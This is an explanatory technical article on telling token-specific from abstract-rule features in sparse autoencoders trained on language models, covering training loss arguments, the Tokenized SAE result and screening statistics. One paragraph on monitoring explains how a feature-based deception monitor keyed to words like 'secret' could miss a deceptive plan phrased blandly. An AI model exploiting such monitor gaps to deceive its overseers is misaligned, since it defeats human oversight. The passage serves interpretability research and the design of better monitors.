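# How to tell whether a sparse dictionary feature encodes an abstract rule or particular tokens

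## What it means for a feature to encode a rule or a token

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a neural network trained on a language model's internal activity. It rewrites that activity as a sum of components, called features, from a large learned dictionary. Researchers label each feature by looking at the texts on which it fires. Some labels name a word, while others name something more general, such as "repetition" or "backtracking" (dropping a line of reasoning and starting again). A general label is a hypothesis. A feature labeled "backtracking" may fire whenever a passage backtracks, whatever the wording, or only on "wait", a word that often accompanies backtracking.

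The second possibility is common. In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?*, Ma, Liang and colleagues (2026) collected features that fired much more strongly on written-out reasoning than on other text. They inserted a few of the tokens that most activated each feature into text that contained no reasoning. Depending on the model, layer and dataset, 45% to 90% of the features still fired.

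### Tokens, the residual stream and the dictionary

A language model reads and writes text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. Each token has its own vector of numbers, its embedding. A transformer, the usual architecture for language models, keeps one running vector at every token position and changes it only by addition. Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024), in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, write the update at position $i$ and layer $l$ in two steps:

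$$x_i^{\text{mid},l} = x_i^{l-1} + \text{Attn}^l(X_{\leq i}^{l-1}), \qquad x_i^l = x_i^{\text{mid},l} + \text{FFN}^l(x_i^{\text{mid},l})$$

The attention block (Attn) brings in information from earlier positions. The feedforward block (FFN) works only on the vector at its own position. The vectors that these blocks update make up the residual stream. After the last layer, the model converts the final vector into a score, or logit, for every token in the vocabulary, then converts these scores into probabilities for the next token.

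At the position of the word "dog", the vector starts as only the embedding of "dog". Any information it later carries about the preceding words comes through attention. A feature that tracks a relation between words depends on this added information, while a feature for the word "dog" does not.

An SAE takes the vector $x$ from one layer and one position. In the form that Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, used on Anthropic's model Claude 3 Sonnet, the encoder computes an activation $f_i$ for each feature, and the decoder adds up the features' directions $d_i$ in proportion to those activations:

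$$f_i(x) = \text{ReLU}(w_i \cdot x + b_i), \qquad \hat{x} = b^{\text{dec}} + \sum_i f_i(x)\, d_i$$

ReLU turns negative numbers into zero, so a feature is silent unless $w_i \cdot x$ outweighs a negative bias. Training minimises a reconstruction loss plus a sparsity penalty:

$$\mathcal{L} = \|x - \hat{x}\|^2 + \lambda \sum_i f_i(x)\, \|d_i\|$$

The first term penalizes error in reconstructing $x$. The second penalizes features in proportion to their activation, so that few are active at once. Templeton and colleagues' largest dictionary had about 34 million features, but on average fewer than 300 were active on any one token.

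A small example with invented numbers shows the parts at work. Take a residual stream with only two dimensions, where the first stands for "this token is *dog*" and the second for "this token is a repetition". An unrepeated "dog" gives the vector (3, 0), some other repeated word gives (0, 4), and a repeated "dog" gives (3, 4). The dictionary has three features, with a decoder bias of zero:

| Feature | Encoder weights | Encoder bias | Decoder direction | Activation on (3, 4) |
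|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1, −1) | 0 | (1, 0) | 3 − 4 = −1, so 0 |
| 2 | (−2, 1) | 0 | (0, 1) | −6 + 4 = −2, so 0 |
| 3 | (2, 1.5) | −7.2 | (0.6, 0.8) | 6 + 6 − 7.2 = 4.8 |

The reconstruction is 4.8 × (0.6, 0.8) = (2.88, 3.84), and the squared error is 0.12² + 0.16² = 0.04. With λ = 0.1 the penalty is 0.48, so the total loss is 0.52. Features 1 and 2 could rebuild the vector perfectly with activations of 3 and 4, but the penalty would be 0.70. The loss on this vector is therefore lower when a single feature stands for "repeated *dog*".

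Feature 2 has a decoder direction that is pure repetition, and it fires on (0, 4), but it does not fire when the repeated word is "dog". The label "repetition" therefore describes what the feature writes but not exactly when it fires. *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?* (Liu and Deng, 2026) helps with such cases by treating a feature as a pair of an encoder that reads from the residual stream and a decoder that writes to it.

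### Five readings of one feature

The narrowest interpretation of a feature is that it encodes a single token. Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues (2023), in *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*, found features that fire only on apostrophes, only on full stops or only on "the". Such a feature may still fire on only some occurrences of its token. One apostrophe feature did not fire on every apostrophe, and two others fired in contexts such as "we'll" and "don't". Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Monosemanticity*, counted over a hundred features in one dictionary that respond mainly to "the", each in a different context.

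A feature may fire on a single token or on a fixed phrase, like the one Bricken and colleagues found for predicting the "19" in "COVID-19". Both kinds are token-identity features, because the presence of the token or short string is enough to explain their firing. A feature may also respond to a broader class of related words. Templeton and colleagues describe a feature for transit infrastructure that fires on trains, ferries, tunnels and even wormholes. It covers many words but need not involve any relation between them.

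The remaining two readings do involve a relation. A token-specific rule feature activates only when the relation and a particular token occur together. *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations* (2026) evaluates SAEs against concepts of this type. Each concept pairs a word with a grammatical position, such as "actor" as the subject of the sentence. A feature that matched this example would not activate on "actor" as an object or on any other noun as a subject.

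An abstract rule feature fires when a particular relation holds, whichever tokens are involved. The addition feature found by Templeton and colleagues is a good candidate. It fires on the function name "bar" in code where "bar" adds two numbers, but not where "bar" multiplies them. It also fires when "bar" calls another function that does the adding. The name is the same in every case, so it cannot explain why the feature fires in some and not others.

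Researchers distinguish rules from tokens in different ways. *Beyond Token Scale* (2026) uses a judge to classify each feature as either a surface rule (which includes exact tokens, fixed phrases and local syntax) or a semantic or functional concept. Under that rubric, a feature for animal words could count as semantic even though it encodes no relation.

Two patterns of three words make the readings easier to compare. In ABA the third word repeats the first, and in ABB it repeats the second. The patterns come from a 1999 experiment by Marcus and colleagues, who reported that seven-month-old infants could apply such rules to syllables they had never heard. *ManyBabies 3* (Visser, Geambasu and colleagues, 2026) tested the idea again in 30 laboratories and found no sign of rule learning in the 650 infants analysed. That result puts the claim about infants in doubt, but the patterns are still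 useful because an experimenter can fill them with any words.

"Dog cat dog" is ABA and "cat dog dog" is ABB. They contain the same tokens and end in the same one. Suppose that a feature fires on the last word of "dog cat dog", and that each word is one token. The readings then predict the following for the last word of some other texts:

| Reading | dog cat dog | cat dog dog | dog cat cat | dog pen dog | cup pen cup |
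|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The token "dog" | fires | fires | silent | fires | silent |
| The phrase "cat dog" | fires | silent | silent | silent | silent |
| Animal words | fires | fires | fires | fires | silent |
| ABA, but only with "dog" | fires | silent | silent | fires | silent |
| ABA with any words | fires | silent | silent | fires | fires |

The last position starts from the same embedding in the first two texts, so any difference in activation there must come from the earlier words. A feature that fires equally on both is responding to "dog" or to animals. A feature that fires on only one of them can't yet be labelled "ABA", because a detector for the phrase "cat dog" does the same. Separating the last three readings requires new words, and a serious test needs many sets of them. A supposed ABB feature might also respond to any immediate repetition, since ABB contains two equal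 neighbours and ABA does not. As Visser and colleagues recount, Marcus and colleagues dealt with this by also comparing ABB with AAB.

### Why a list of top texts cannot decide

Researchers usually label a feature by running a large corpus through the model, sorting the texts by how strongly the feature fires, and reading the top ten or twenty. It is often hard to tell from these texts whether the feature encodes a rule or particular tokens, because a rule and its usual words seldom appear separately in ordinary text.

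Suppose that 95% of the passages containing "wait" also backtrack, and that a feature detects only the word, with a firing strength unrelated to backtracking. In a list of twenty texts on which the feature fires, nineteen will backtrack on average. The chance that all twenty will, even though the feature detects only the word, is 0.95²⁰, or about 36%.

Text that uses the word where the rule doesn't apply, such as "wait for the bus", could expose the mistake, but it is rare in the corpus just described. Text where the rule applies but the word is absent, such as "that sum is wrong, so go back to the second line", could also expose it, but a word detector doesn't fire on such text, so it never appears in the list. Reading top texts can therefore show that a feature sometimes fires when it should not, but it can't show the cases the feature misses. Templeton and colleagues similarly could score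 how reliably a concept was present when a feature fired, but found it harder to measure how reliably the feature fired when the concept was present.

Before SAEs came into use, researchers knew that top texts could mislead. *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* (Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues, 2021) studied single neurons in BERT, an earlier language model. One neuron's top sentences from Quora were questions about the meaning of songs, while its top sentences from Wikipedia began with dates. Across four collections of text, the neurons had an average of 2.5 distinct patterns each.

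Bolukbasi and colleagues recommend checking any interpretation on several datasets. Bricken and colleagues sampled texts from the whole range of activation strengths, because weaker activations can reveal a second, unrelated meaning. Both precautions are sensible, but neither can show whether a feature encodes "wait" or backtracking if the two occur together in every corpus and at every activation strength. Somebody has to write or find texts in which one occurs without the other.

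### Firing, use and possession of the rule

Even with the right texts, it is easy to confuse three questions about a feature. The first is what makes it fire, which concerns the encoder. Ma and colleagues give a strict standard for reasoning features. Such a feature must fire reliably on reasoning and much less on other text, stay silent on other text that contains phrases typical of reasoning, such as "therefore", and remain stable when someone rewords the reasoning. The same conditions describe any abstract rule feature if another relation replaces reasoning.

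Whether the model uses a feature is a separate question from what the feature encodes. An SAE learns only from activations, so its features could in theory reflect patterns in the text that play no part in the model's computation, as Bricken and colleagues point out. They trained a dictionary on a model whose weights they had randomly shuffled and still obtained many single-token features. A clean token feature is therefore weak evidence that the model has learned anything. To test whether the model uses a feature, researchers ablate it by setting $f_i$ to zero, which subtracts $f_i d_i$ from the residual stream, and measure how the output changes.

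The tokens a feature fires on can differ from the tokens it makes more likely. One feature described by Bricken and colleagues fires most strongly on "the" in mathematical text and raises the probability of words like "denominator". Steering, which changes a feature's activation to see how the output changes, can also mislead. Ma and colleagues note that increasing the activation of a feature for "wait" can make a model write "wait" more often, which changes the style of its text, even if the feature doesn't represent backtracking.

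The last question is whether the model has the rule at all. In *Emergent Symbolic Mechanisms Support Abstract Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Yang, Campbell and colleagues (2025) gave Llama3-70B two complete examples of ABA or ABB, made of random tokens, and an unfinished third. It completed the third correctly 95% of the time. They then looked for the attention heads responsible. Heads are units that work side by side in an attention block. They copied a head's output from a run on one pattern into a run on the other, and checked whether the model's answer moved towards the first pattern. The heads that passed this test formed one group in the early layers and another in the middle layers. When they switched off the strongest heads in either group, the probability of the right answer quickly fell to zero.

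The outputs of these heads mostly reflected a token's role in the pattern, though they kept some trace of which token it was. This is good evidence that the model has the rule, but it gives no reason to expect a single SAE feature for ABA, since a dictionary could split the same information among many features, some of them specific to particular tokens. Dictionaries also have gaps. Claude 3 Sonnet could list all the London boroughs, but Templeton and colleagues found features for only about 60% of them. A search that finds no abstract feature therefore doesn't show that the model lacks the rule.

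### What depends on the answer

Which question matters most depends on how the feature will be used. Bricken and colleagues list monitoring as one possible use, in which an operator watches whether a particular feature activates while the model runs. Suppose a feature is labeled "deception" but activates on words such as "secret" and "lie". It will cause a false alarm on a spy novel, and it will miss a deceptive plan written in bland language without giving the operator any sign of the miss. Tests on ordinary text would not reveal this failure if the deceptive passages in it usually contain those words. Templeton and colleagues caution that knowing about lies is different from lying, so even an abstract deception feature would leave some doubt about whether the model is being deceptive.

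Explaining why a model gave a certain answer requires knowing both what activates a feature and whether the model uses it. For example, "The model backtracked because its backtracking feature came on" is wrong if the feature responds to the token "wait" rather than to backtracking, and it explains nothing if ablating the feature has no effect. Evidence about what activates one feature, or how the model uses it, is not enough to show that the model lacks an ability.

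The tests are ordered roughly by effort, starting with the easiest. Token statistics and the SAE's weights come first, because they can screen thousands of features for an obvious attachment to particular words. A language model then writes an automated explanation from texts on which the feature fires, which provides a hypothesis to test. Counterfactual inputs change either the rule or the words while keeping the other fixed, and token injection checks whether the words most associated with the feature are enough to activate it by themselves. If the feature responds to the rule with some tokens and not with others, the next step is to look for neighbouring features that cover the missing cases. Ablation and steering follow, because a change in the output is hard to interpret until it is clear what the feature responds to.

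## Why sparse training favours features tied to particular words

Before testing a feature, a researcher already has reason to expect that it is tied to particular words, because both terms of the SAE's training loss favour such features. Features reduce the reconstruction error most when they capture what is common and large in the model's activations, and a good part of that depends only on the latest token. The sparsity penalty is lower when a description uses few features, and a recurring word is easier to describe with few features than a behaviour that takes a different form each time.

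### Activations resemble those of the last token alone

An SAE learns from one vector per token position, and every position counts equally. Dooms and Wilhelm (2025) argue in *Tokenized SAEs* that this biases the dictionary towards n-grams (short strings of n tokens), because a few of them make up so much of ordinary text. In OpenWebText, a public collection of web pages, many n-grams occur more than a million times as often as an arbitrary n-gram.

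The imbalance matters because the vector at a token such as "the" stays similar across contexts. Dooms and Wilhelm ran about 38,000 prompts through several models and compared the vector at each prompt's last position with the vector the model produces when given only that token after the start-of-text marker. The cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for vectors at right angles, was high in every model and at every layer. In GPT-2 small, a 12-layer model from OpenAI, the last three tokens were generally enough to approximate the vector from the full prompt.

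High cosine similarity is weak evidence by itself. Delisle and Tan (2026), in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, found that a single direction accounts for 70% to 99.9% of the variance in the middle-layer activations of ten models. A few enormous values cause this. They depend little on the text, so two vectors that both contain them will look similar whatever their tokens are. In some models these values occur mainly at the first position, so comparing last positions avoids most of them. But in Qwen-2.5-7B, the direction still accounts for 99.7% of the variance when the first position is excluded.

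Ranking tokens by similarity gives better evidence. In more than 20% of prompts, the full vector was closer to the vector for its own last token than to the vector for any other token, counting spelling variants such as "The" and "the" as one. This would almost never happen by chance, because the vocabularies contain roughly 50,000 to 256,000 tokens. A component that all the vectors share can't explain it either, because it raises every similarity.

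*Half the Nonlinearity Is Wasted* (2026) reports that the embedding keeps a length of about 3.1 while the part that the layers add grows from 6.3 at layer 1 to 9.7 at layer 23. A vector can move far from the raw embedding and still depend mostly on its token, because the layers also process a token that stands alone, and the lone-token vectors include that processing.

The n-gram approximation resembles the full vector only in the sense that the distance between them is small. A longer post, also titled *Tokenized SAEs*, notes that the model predicts much worse from the approximation than from the full vector. The difference between the two vectors is therefore short but important to the output, and it could well contain a rule. An SAE's reconstruction error measures only the length of such a difference.

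### What frequency predicts

Michaud, Gorton and McGrath (2025), in *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds*, give a formula for the effect of frequency. Suppose that each activation is a sum of components, and that component $i$ is present in a fraction $p_i$ of activations. If the dictionary devotes $n_i$ features to component $i$, and $L_i(n_i)$ is the loss on that component when it is present, the expected loss is

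$$\sum_i p_i L_i(n_i)$$

In the simplest case, every component is either absent or present with size 1. A component that is present adds 1 to the loss if it has no feature and $\lambda$ if it has one, so adding the feature saves $p_i(1-\lambda)$ on average. A dictionary with $N$ features therefore does best by covering the $N$ most frequent components.

With $\lambda = 0.1$, a feature for a token that fills 5% of positions lowers the loss by 0.045. A feature for a rule that applies at one position in 10,000 lowers it by 0.00009, which is 500 times less. Every token and phrase more common than the rule will get a feature before the rule does.

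However, the formula ranks components by frequency, not abstraction. Repetition in general is at least as frequent as repetition of "dog", so if the model represents all repetition along one direction, the formula ranks that direction ahead of any version tied to a single word. Abstract rules come late in the ranking only because few are as common as the word "the".

The formula also leaves out differences in size between real components, and larger components save more. Michaud and colleagues assume that each dictionary feature serves one component, but they accept that feature absorption (a general feature failing to activate where a narrower one activates instead) breaks this assumption. They also show that a common component with several dimensions could keep taking up new features while rarer components get none. They could not determine whether this happens in real SAEs.

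### Token features in GPT-2, and a way to remove them

Dooms and Wilhelm tested the prediction on a public SAE for layer 8 of GPT-2 small. A single token was enough to activate 76% of its features. The other 24% include the most promising candidates for more abstract features. Dooms and Wilhelm also tested the 212,000 most common n-grams of up to six tokens. The *Tokenized SAEs* post reports that the share of features that respond to no short n-gram is also about 24%. These features showed more interesting semantic behaviour than the rest.

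The 76% figure overstates the number of token-identity features, because a feature may fire on a lone token and still depend on context in running text. Dooms and Wilhelm checked whether the lone tokens predicted what each feature fired on in longer prompts. Among the 76%, the top token matched for 39% of features and at least one token matched for 66%, or about 30% and 50% of the whole dictionary. The other 24% are not necessarily abstract. The post points out that a feature may fail to fire on short strings because it depends on position in the text.

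Some of this attachment to tokens would appear even if the model had learned nothing, as Bricken and colleagues showed with their shuffled model. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, trained SAEs on models from the open Pythia family, both as released and with random weights. They measured how widely each feature's activation spread over different tokens. In the random models, features tended to depend on one or a few tokens regardless of depth. In the trained models, the spread grew from layer to layer. When they replaced each token's embedding in a trained model with fresh random noise, so that no token had a consistent vector, the spread was high at every layer. Features therefore seem to attach to tokens when the same token keeps producing a similar vector.

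If an SAE uses features on tokens because it has to reconstruct them, then another way of reconstructing tokens should free those features. Dooms and Wilhelm added a lookup table with one learned vector for each token $t$ in the vocabulary:

$$\hat{x} = W_{\text{dec}} f(x) + b_{\text{dec}} + W_{\text{lookup}}(t)$$

The encoder doesn't change. The table supplies a standard reconstruction for the current token, so the features only have to supply what the context adds. Each table entry starts from the activation for its token alone, and training adjusts it.

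With the lookup table, SAEs matched the reconstruction quality of ordinary SAEs using about 25% fewer active features, and reached the ordinary SAEs' final scores six to ten times faster. Fewer than 5% of their features fired strongly on any single token. The next table compares ordinary Top-K SAEs, which keep only the K largest activations at each position, with versions that have a lookup table. The first three rows show how much the model's prediction loss rises when the SAE's output replaces the real activation. The last two rows show average ratings from a blind review of 20 features per SAE. Ratings run from 1 to 5, and a complexity of 1 means the feature responds to a single token.

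| Measure | Top-K SAE | With lookup table |
|---|---|---|
| Added loss, Pythia-1.4B, layer 12 | 7.6% | 4.5% |
| Added loss, Pythia-1.4B, layer 16 | 8.1% | 5.5% |
| Added loss, Pythia-1.4B, layer 20 | 15.5% | 12.1% |
| Complexity, GPT-2 small, layer 8 | 1.7 | 3.0 |
| Consistency, GPT-2 small, layer 8 | 3.4 | 4.2 |

The ratings come from a small sample, and the Pythia SAEs had little training. The loss comparison is also a little unfair, since the table adds about 50,000 vectors to a GPT-2 dictionary of about 12,000 features. In the comments on the *Tokenized SAEs* post, the researchers reply that an SAE with about 6,000 features and a table beat an ordinary one with about 49,000. The larger SAE was still improving when its training stopped, so this doesn't fully answer the objection. The table also has a drawback, since 10% to 50% of the features in the GPT-2 versions never fired usefully.

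The experiment is still the best evidence for the frequency argument, because it changes the supposed cause and produces the expected effect. But it doesn't show that the freed features encode rules. Several of the first 25 features in one of the new dictionaries still responded to parts of words or to word pairs such as "shown that". Another fired only when the current token had already appeared in the prompt, so it may be an abstract repetition feature.

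Removing token information from the encoder as well was a mistake. A feature for the Golden Gate Bridge normally fires on "Golden", "Gate" and "Bridge", each in the right context. In SAEs whose encoders had no access to the token directions, such features tended not to fire directly. Many useful features apparently depend on both the token and its context.

### Sparsity keeps the cue and drops the variation

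Ma and colleagues give a separate argument, which doesn't depend on how common a word is. They write the activation on a piece of reasoning as

$$h = a v_1 + b g$$

Here $v_1$ is the direction of a cue such as "wait", and its strength $a$ is the same in every passage. The vector $g$ represents everything that varies between pieces of reasoning, such as phrasing and the division into steps. It is random, with an average squared length of 1, and spreads evenly over $k-1$ directions at right angles to each other and to the cue. The dictionary is perfect, with one feature for each of the $k$ directions, so any loss of information must come from the sparsity penalty.

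The activations $z$ minimise the usual SAE loss. Because the directions are at right angles, each one can be solved separately. Where $h$ has size $x$ along a direction, the best $z$ minimises

$$(x - z)^2 + \lambda |z|$$

For positive $x$, setting the derivative to zero gives $z = x - \lambda/2$. If $x$ is smaller than $\lambda/2$, the best choice is $z = 0$. Negative values work the same way with the sign reversed. Every direction therefore loses up to $\lambda/2$, whatever the size of $x$.

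The cue loses $\lambda/2$ once. The varied part has $k-1$ components, each with a typical size of only $b/\sqrt{k-1}$. As $k$ grows, most of them fall below $\lambda/2$ and disappear. The theorem bounds the expected share of the varied part's squared length that survives in the activations:

$$\frac{\mathbb{E}\,\|z_{2:k}\|^2}{b^2} \leq \Psi(u) = \sqrt{\frac{2}{\pi}}\,\frac{e^{-u^2/2}}{u}, \qquad u = \frac{\lambda\sqrt{k-1}}{2b}$$

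Take $a = b = 1$ and $\lambda = 0.2$, so that the threshold is 0.1. The cue comes back with a strength of 0.9. The varied part has the same average squared length as the cue, but much less of it survives:

| Directions in the varied part, $k-1$ | Typical size of one component | $u$ | Upper bound on share recovered | Expected share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.10 | 1 | 48% | 15% |
| 400 | 0.05 | 2 | 5% | 1.2% |
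| 900 | 0.03 | 3 | 0.3% | 0.04% |

The last column gives the directly calculated expectation, which shows that the suppression is stronger than the theorem guarantees.

The argument is weaker for Top-K SAEs. Ma and colleagues prove that the recovered share is at most $K(2\ln(2(k-1)) + 2)/(k-1)$. With $K = 10$ and 900 directions, this bound is 19%. With $K = 64$, the setting that Delisle and Tan used, the bound exceeds 100%, so it rules nothing out. Direct calculation gives about a third, which is far more than 0.04%. In either case, the SAE keeps the cue as long as it is larger than all but a few of the other components.

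### A stable direction for the rule would survive too

The mathematics is correct, but the equation for $h$ has no term for the rule. It represents backtracking as a cue plus variation, meaning whatever differs between cases of backtracking. A feature for the abstract rule should ignore those differences, because discarding them does not remove the rule.

Suppose instead that the model has one stable direction $r$ for backtracking itself, at right angles to the others and with strength $c$:

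$$h = a v_1 + c r + b g$$

The same calculation gives the rule feature an activation of $c - \lambda/2$. With $c = 1$, this is 0.9, the same as the cue's activation. The penalty removes the rule only if $c$ is below $\lambda/2$, and it would also remove an equally weak cue. The theorem establishes that sparsity favours a stable direction over variation spread thinly across many directions, so sparsity favours words over rules only if the model has no stable direction for the rule.

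Whether a stable direction exists for an abstract rule depends on the model and may vary by rule. Yang, Campbell and colleagues found attention heads for ABA patterns whose outputs mostly reflected a token's role, so a stable direction for that role is plausible. "Reasoning" is a much looser category. Deduction, checking a sum and imagining an alternative may have no direction in common, in which case no single feature could represent them all.

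The even spread of $g$ is another strong assumption. Suppose that each piece of reasoning uses only four of the 900 directions, each with a size of 0.5. The total squared length is still 1, but each component keeps 0.4, so the share recovered is 4 × 0.4² = 64%. Real differences in phrasing may well have this form, since a passage uses a few expressions out of many. The argument therefore depends on how many directions each piece of reasoning uses, as well as on how many the variation covers overall.

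Learning the dictionary can favour the cue in another way. Ma and colleagues fix the dictionary in advance, with separate entries for separate directions, whereas a real SAE can learn a single entry that combines two. If "wait" and backtracking always occur together, sparsity favours one combined feature over two separate ones, as it did for "repeated *dog*" in the earlier example. The combined feature still includes the rule's direction, but ties it to a word. Text that backtracks without "wait" makes this feature less useful, so the variety of wording in the training data matters.

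Ma and colleagues present the theory as motivation for their experiments, not as an account of how SAEs train. They also acknowledge that a feature may respond both to a cue and to some aspect of reasoning, or that information about reasoning may be spread over many features. Their finding that many supposed reasoning features fire on inserted tokens fits the sparsity and frequency arguments equally well.

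### How far the bias goes

SAE training favours components that are frequent, large and consistent in direction from text to text. Common tokens nearly always meet these conditions. It would be too strong to conclude that SAEs are biased against abstraction, because a rule can also meet the conditions and a rare word may not.

Other results support this narrower claim. In *Temporal Sparse Autoencoders*, Bhalla, Oesterling and colleagues (2025) argue that token-specific features result more from the design of SAEs than from a lack of semantic information in the model. They recovered more of that information from the same models by changing the training loss. *Beyond Token Scale* also notes that training SAEs to reconstruct individual tokens rewards capturing both surface detail and meaning. *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (2026) compares SAEs trained from different random starting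 points. The features that recurred ranged from single words to higher-level concepts with many wordings, while those that did not recur ranged from punctuation to fragments of words. Ordinary SAE training therefore finds some abstract concepts repeatedly, but recurrence doesn't show that a feature is abstract, because features for single words recur too.

The number of token features to expect depends on the dictionary. They are most likely in early layers, and *Single-Token Features as Extreme Monosemanticity* reports that their number also varies greatly with the training objective. Dooms and Wilhelm found that larger dictionaries have more features that respond to only a few tokens. A larger SAE has room for rarer components but also for more individual words, so it is not necessarily a better place to look for a rule.

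A high reconstruction score is only weak evidence that an SAE has a feature for a given rule. Delisle and Tan trained SAEs on Qwen-2.5-7B that explained 99.96% of the variance, but nearly all of that variance lay along a single dominant direction. Outside that direction, the SAEs left 33% of the variance unexplained. If a rule seems to have no feature, it is worth subtracting the reconstruction from the original activation and checking whether the rule can be read from what remains.

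## Screening features with token statistics, weights and gradients

An SAE for a single layer often has 16,000 features or more, too many to write test texts for each one. Researchers can first sort the features with measures that need no new text. These measures use a record of where each feature fired, the weights of the SAE and the language model, or gradients, which show how much a small change in the input would change a feature's activation.

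A researcher can drop some features immediately. One of Dooms and Wilhelm's dictionaries with a lookup table contained a group of features whose encoder and decoder directions had a cosine similarity of about 0.9. Their activations never exceeded 3, and activations that weak probably reflect nothing in the input. A cutoff near 0.9 doesn't suit every dictionary, though. Liu and Deng measured an average similarity of about 0.8 in SAEs for Gemma-2-9B, so a value near 0.9 is weaker evidence against a feature there.

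### How activation spreads over tokens

The simplest statistic adds up a feature's activation separately for each token. Let $A_t$ be the total activation on token $t$ across a corpus, and let $S_{30}$ be the 30 tokens that activate the feature most. Ma and colleagues calculate a token concentration ratio, the share of all activation that falls on those 30 tokens:

$$C = \frac{\sum_{t \in S_{30}} A_t}{\sum_t A_t}$$

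They also calculate the entropy of the distribution over tokens. With $p_t = A_t / \sum_s A_s$ and $N$ different tokens on which the feature fires, a version that runs from 0 to 1 is

$$H_{\text{token}} = \frac{-\sum_t p_t \log_2 p_t}{\log_2 N}$$

Suppose a feature has a total activation of 1,000, with 600 on "wait", 200 on "Wait", 100 on "hold" and 1 on each of 100 other tokens. The top 30 tokens account for 927, so the concentration is 0.93. The entropy is 2.24 bits out of a possible 6.69, so the scaled entropy is 0.33. A feature that spreads its activation evenly over 300 tokens has a concentration of 0.10 and a scaled entropy of 1.

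Ma and colleagues found that concentration was lowest and entropy highest in the middle layers of Gemma-3-4B-Instruct, with similar trends in other models. They therefore looked for reasoning features in the middle and later layers.

Both statistics are unreliable for features that rarely fire. A feature that fires once on each of 20 tokens has a concentration of 1, because all 20 are among its top 30 tokens, and a scaled entropy of 1, because its firings are spread evenly over them. The concentration is evidence for a token feature and the entropy is evidence against one, so it makes sense to require a minimum number of firings before using either statistic.

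A more serious problem is that the statistics record the token a feature fires on, which may not be the token that triggers it. A feature that fires on whatever token comes after "wait" will fire on hundreds of different tokens and have a low concentration, even though a single word explains it completely.

### Whether one word dominates the top of the list

Other statistics use only a feature's strongest activations, which public databases already store. Cho, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Are Single-Token Sparse Autoencoder Features Causally Necessary?*, took the top 20 activating tokens for each feature from one such database, Neuronpedia. If $v_1$ and $v_2$ are the two highest activation values, and $n_{\max}$ of the $k = 20$ entries are forms of the same word, then

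$$\text{gap ratio} = \frac{v_1 - v_2}{v_1}, \qquad \text{lexical purity} = \frac{n_{\max}}{k}$$

Cho and colleagues count a feature as single-token if its gap ratio is at least 0.3, its purity is at least 0.6, and its top token is a complete word. They recognise a complete word by the marker, usually a space, that begins it. For example, if a feature's top entry is "follow" at 10.0, its second is "follows" at 6.5, and 14 of the 20 entries are forms of "follow", the gap ratio is (10.0 − 6.5)/10.0 = 0.35 and the purity is 14/20 = 0.70.

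Good word detectors can fail the gap-ratio test. A feature that fires at 10.0 on "follow" and at 9.8 on "Follow" has a gap of only 0.02, although both entries are the same word. Features can also pass by chance. Cho and colleagues calculate that 1% of lists with random activation values would have a gap above 0.77, so a gap of 0.3 is weak evidence unless the purity is high too.

### Comparing directions with the vocabulary

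The weights give a check that doesn't depend on any corpus. If a feature's only job is to represent a token, its decoder direction $d_i$ should point roughly the same way as that token's embedding $e_t$. Their cosine similarity measures this:

$$\cos(d_i, e_t) = \frac{d_i \cdot e_t}{\|d_i\|\,\|e_t\|}$$

In the earlier two-dimensional example, "dog" had the vector (3, 0). Feature 1, with direction (1, 0), has a similarity of 1 with it. Feature 2, with direction (0, 1), has a similarity of 0. Feature 3, with direction (0.6, 0.8), has a similarity of 0.6, but it stood for "repeated *dog*". So both token-identity features and token-specific rule features can have a fairly high similarity.

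Cho and colleagues found an average similarity of 0.67 for single-token features in GPT-2 small and 0.39 for the rest, so a similarity of 0.4 for an individual feature is ordinary in that model.

Researchers can also project a feature onto the whole vocabulary, from either side:

$$\ell^{\text{in}}_t = w_i \cdot e_t, \qquad \ell^{\text{out}}_t = \text{norm}(d_i) \cdot u_t$$

$w_i$ contains the encoder weights, $u_t$ is the vector the model uses to calculate the logit of token $t$, and "norm" is the model's final normalisation step. The first score estimates how strongly a token's embedding activates the feature. The second, often called the logit lens, estimates how much the feature, when active, raises the token's logit.

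The input score can make feature 3 look like a "dog" detector, even though the feature requires repetition. Its encoder weights are (2, 1.5), so its score for "dog" is 2 × 3 = 6. But the score leaves out the bias of −7.2, which makes repetition necessary. With the bias included, an unrepeated "dog" gives 6 − 7.2 = −1.2, so the feature doesn't activate.

The token with the highest output score can differ from the token that activates the feature most. Suppose the output vectors are (1, 0) for "dog" and (0, 1) for "again". Ignoring normalisation, feature 3 scores 0.6 for "dog" and 0.8 for "again", so it fires on one word and mainly promotes another. In GPT-2 small, the token with the highest output score was also the top activating token for 89% of Cho and colleagues' single-token features, compared with 12% of their other features.

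Liu and Deng turned these projections into a test for whether a feature's top tokens belong together. A feature passes if it meets three conditions:

- Its ten highest-scoring tokens have similar spellings. The similarity of two tokens is 1 minus the number of single-character edits between them, divided by the length of the longer one. Turning "trust" into "distrust" takes three edits, so their similarity is 1 − 3/8 = 0.625.
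- The embeddings of those ten tokens have a high average cosine similarity.
- The entropy of its top 100 scores is low, which means that a few tokens dominate.

For the output projection, they set each cutoff at the median for a layer two-thirds of the way through the model. About a quarter of the features in two Gemma models passed. In Gemma-2-2B, that share ranges from 50% with loose cutoffs to 10% with strict ones. The pattern across layers varies much less with the cutoffs.

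In the Gemma models, which use the same matrix for embeddings and output vectors, the pass rate is high in the first and last layers and low in the middle. Llama-3.1-8B uses separate matrices. Its pass rate for the input projection is very high in early layers and negligible after the first third of the model, while the rate for the output projection starts near zero and climbs above 50%. Checking only the output projection would miss most of Llama's early token detectors.

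A feature that fails both projections may be neither abstract nor hard to explain, because some features mainly affect which positions the next layer's attention heads attend to. Liu and Deng identified such features by projecting decoder directions onto the attention weights, then ablated them. In every layer they tested, ablating the identified feature affected attention more than ablating a matched control in at least 88% of pairs. A feature that marks a repeated word could plausibly work this way, and its decoder would then not match any word in the vocabulary.

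### A census of single-token features

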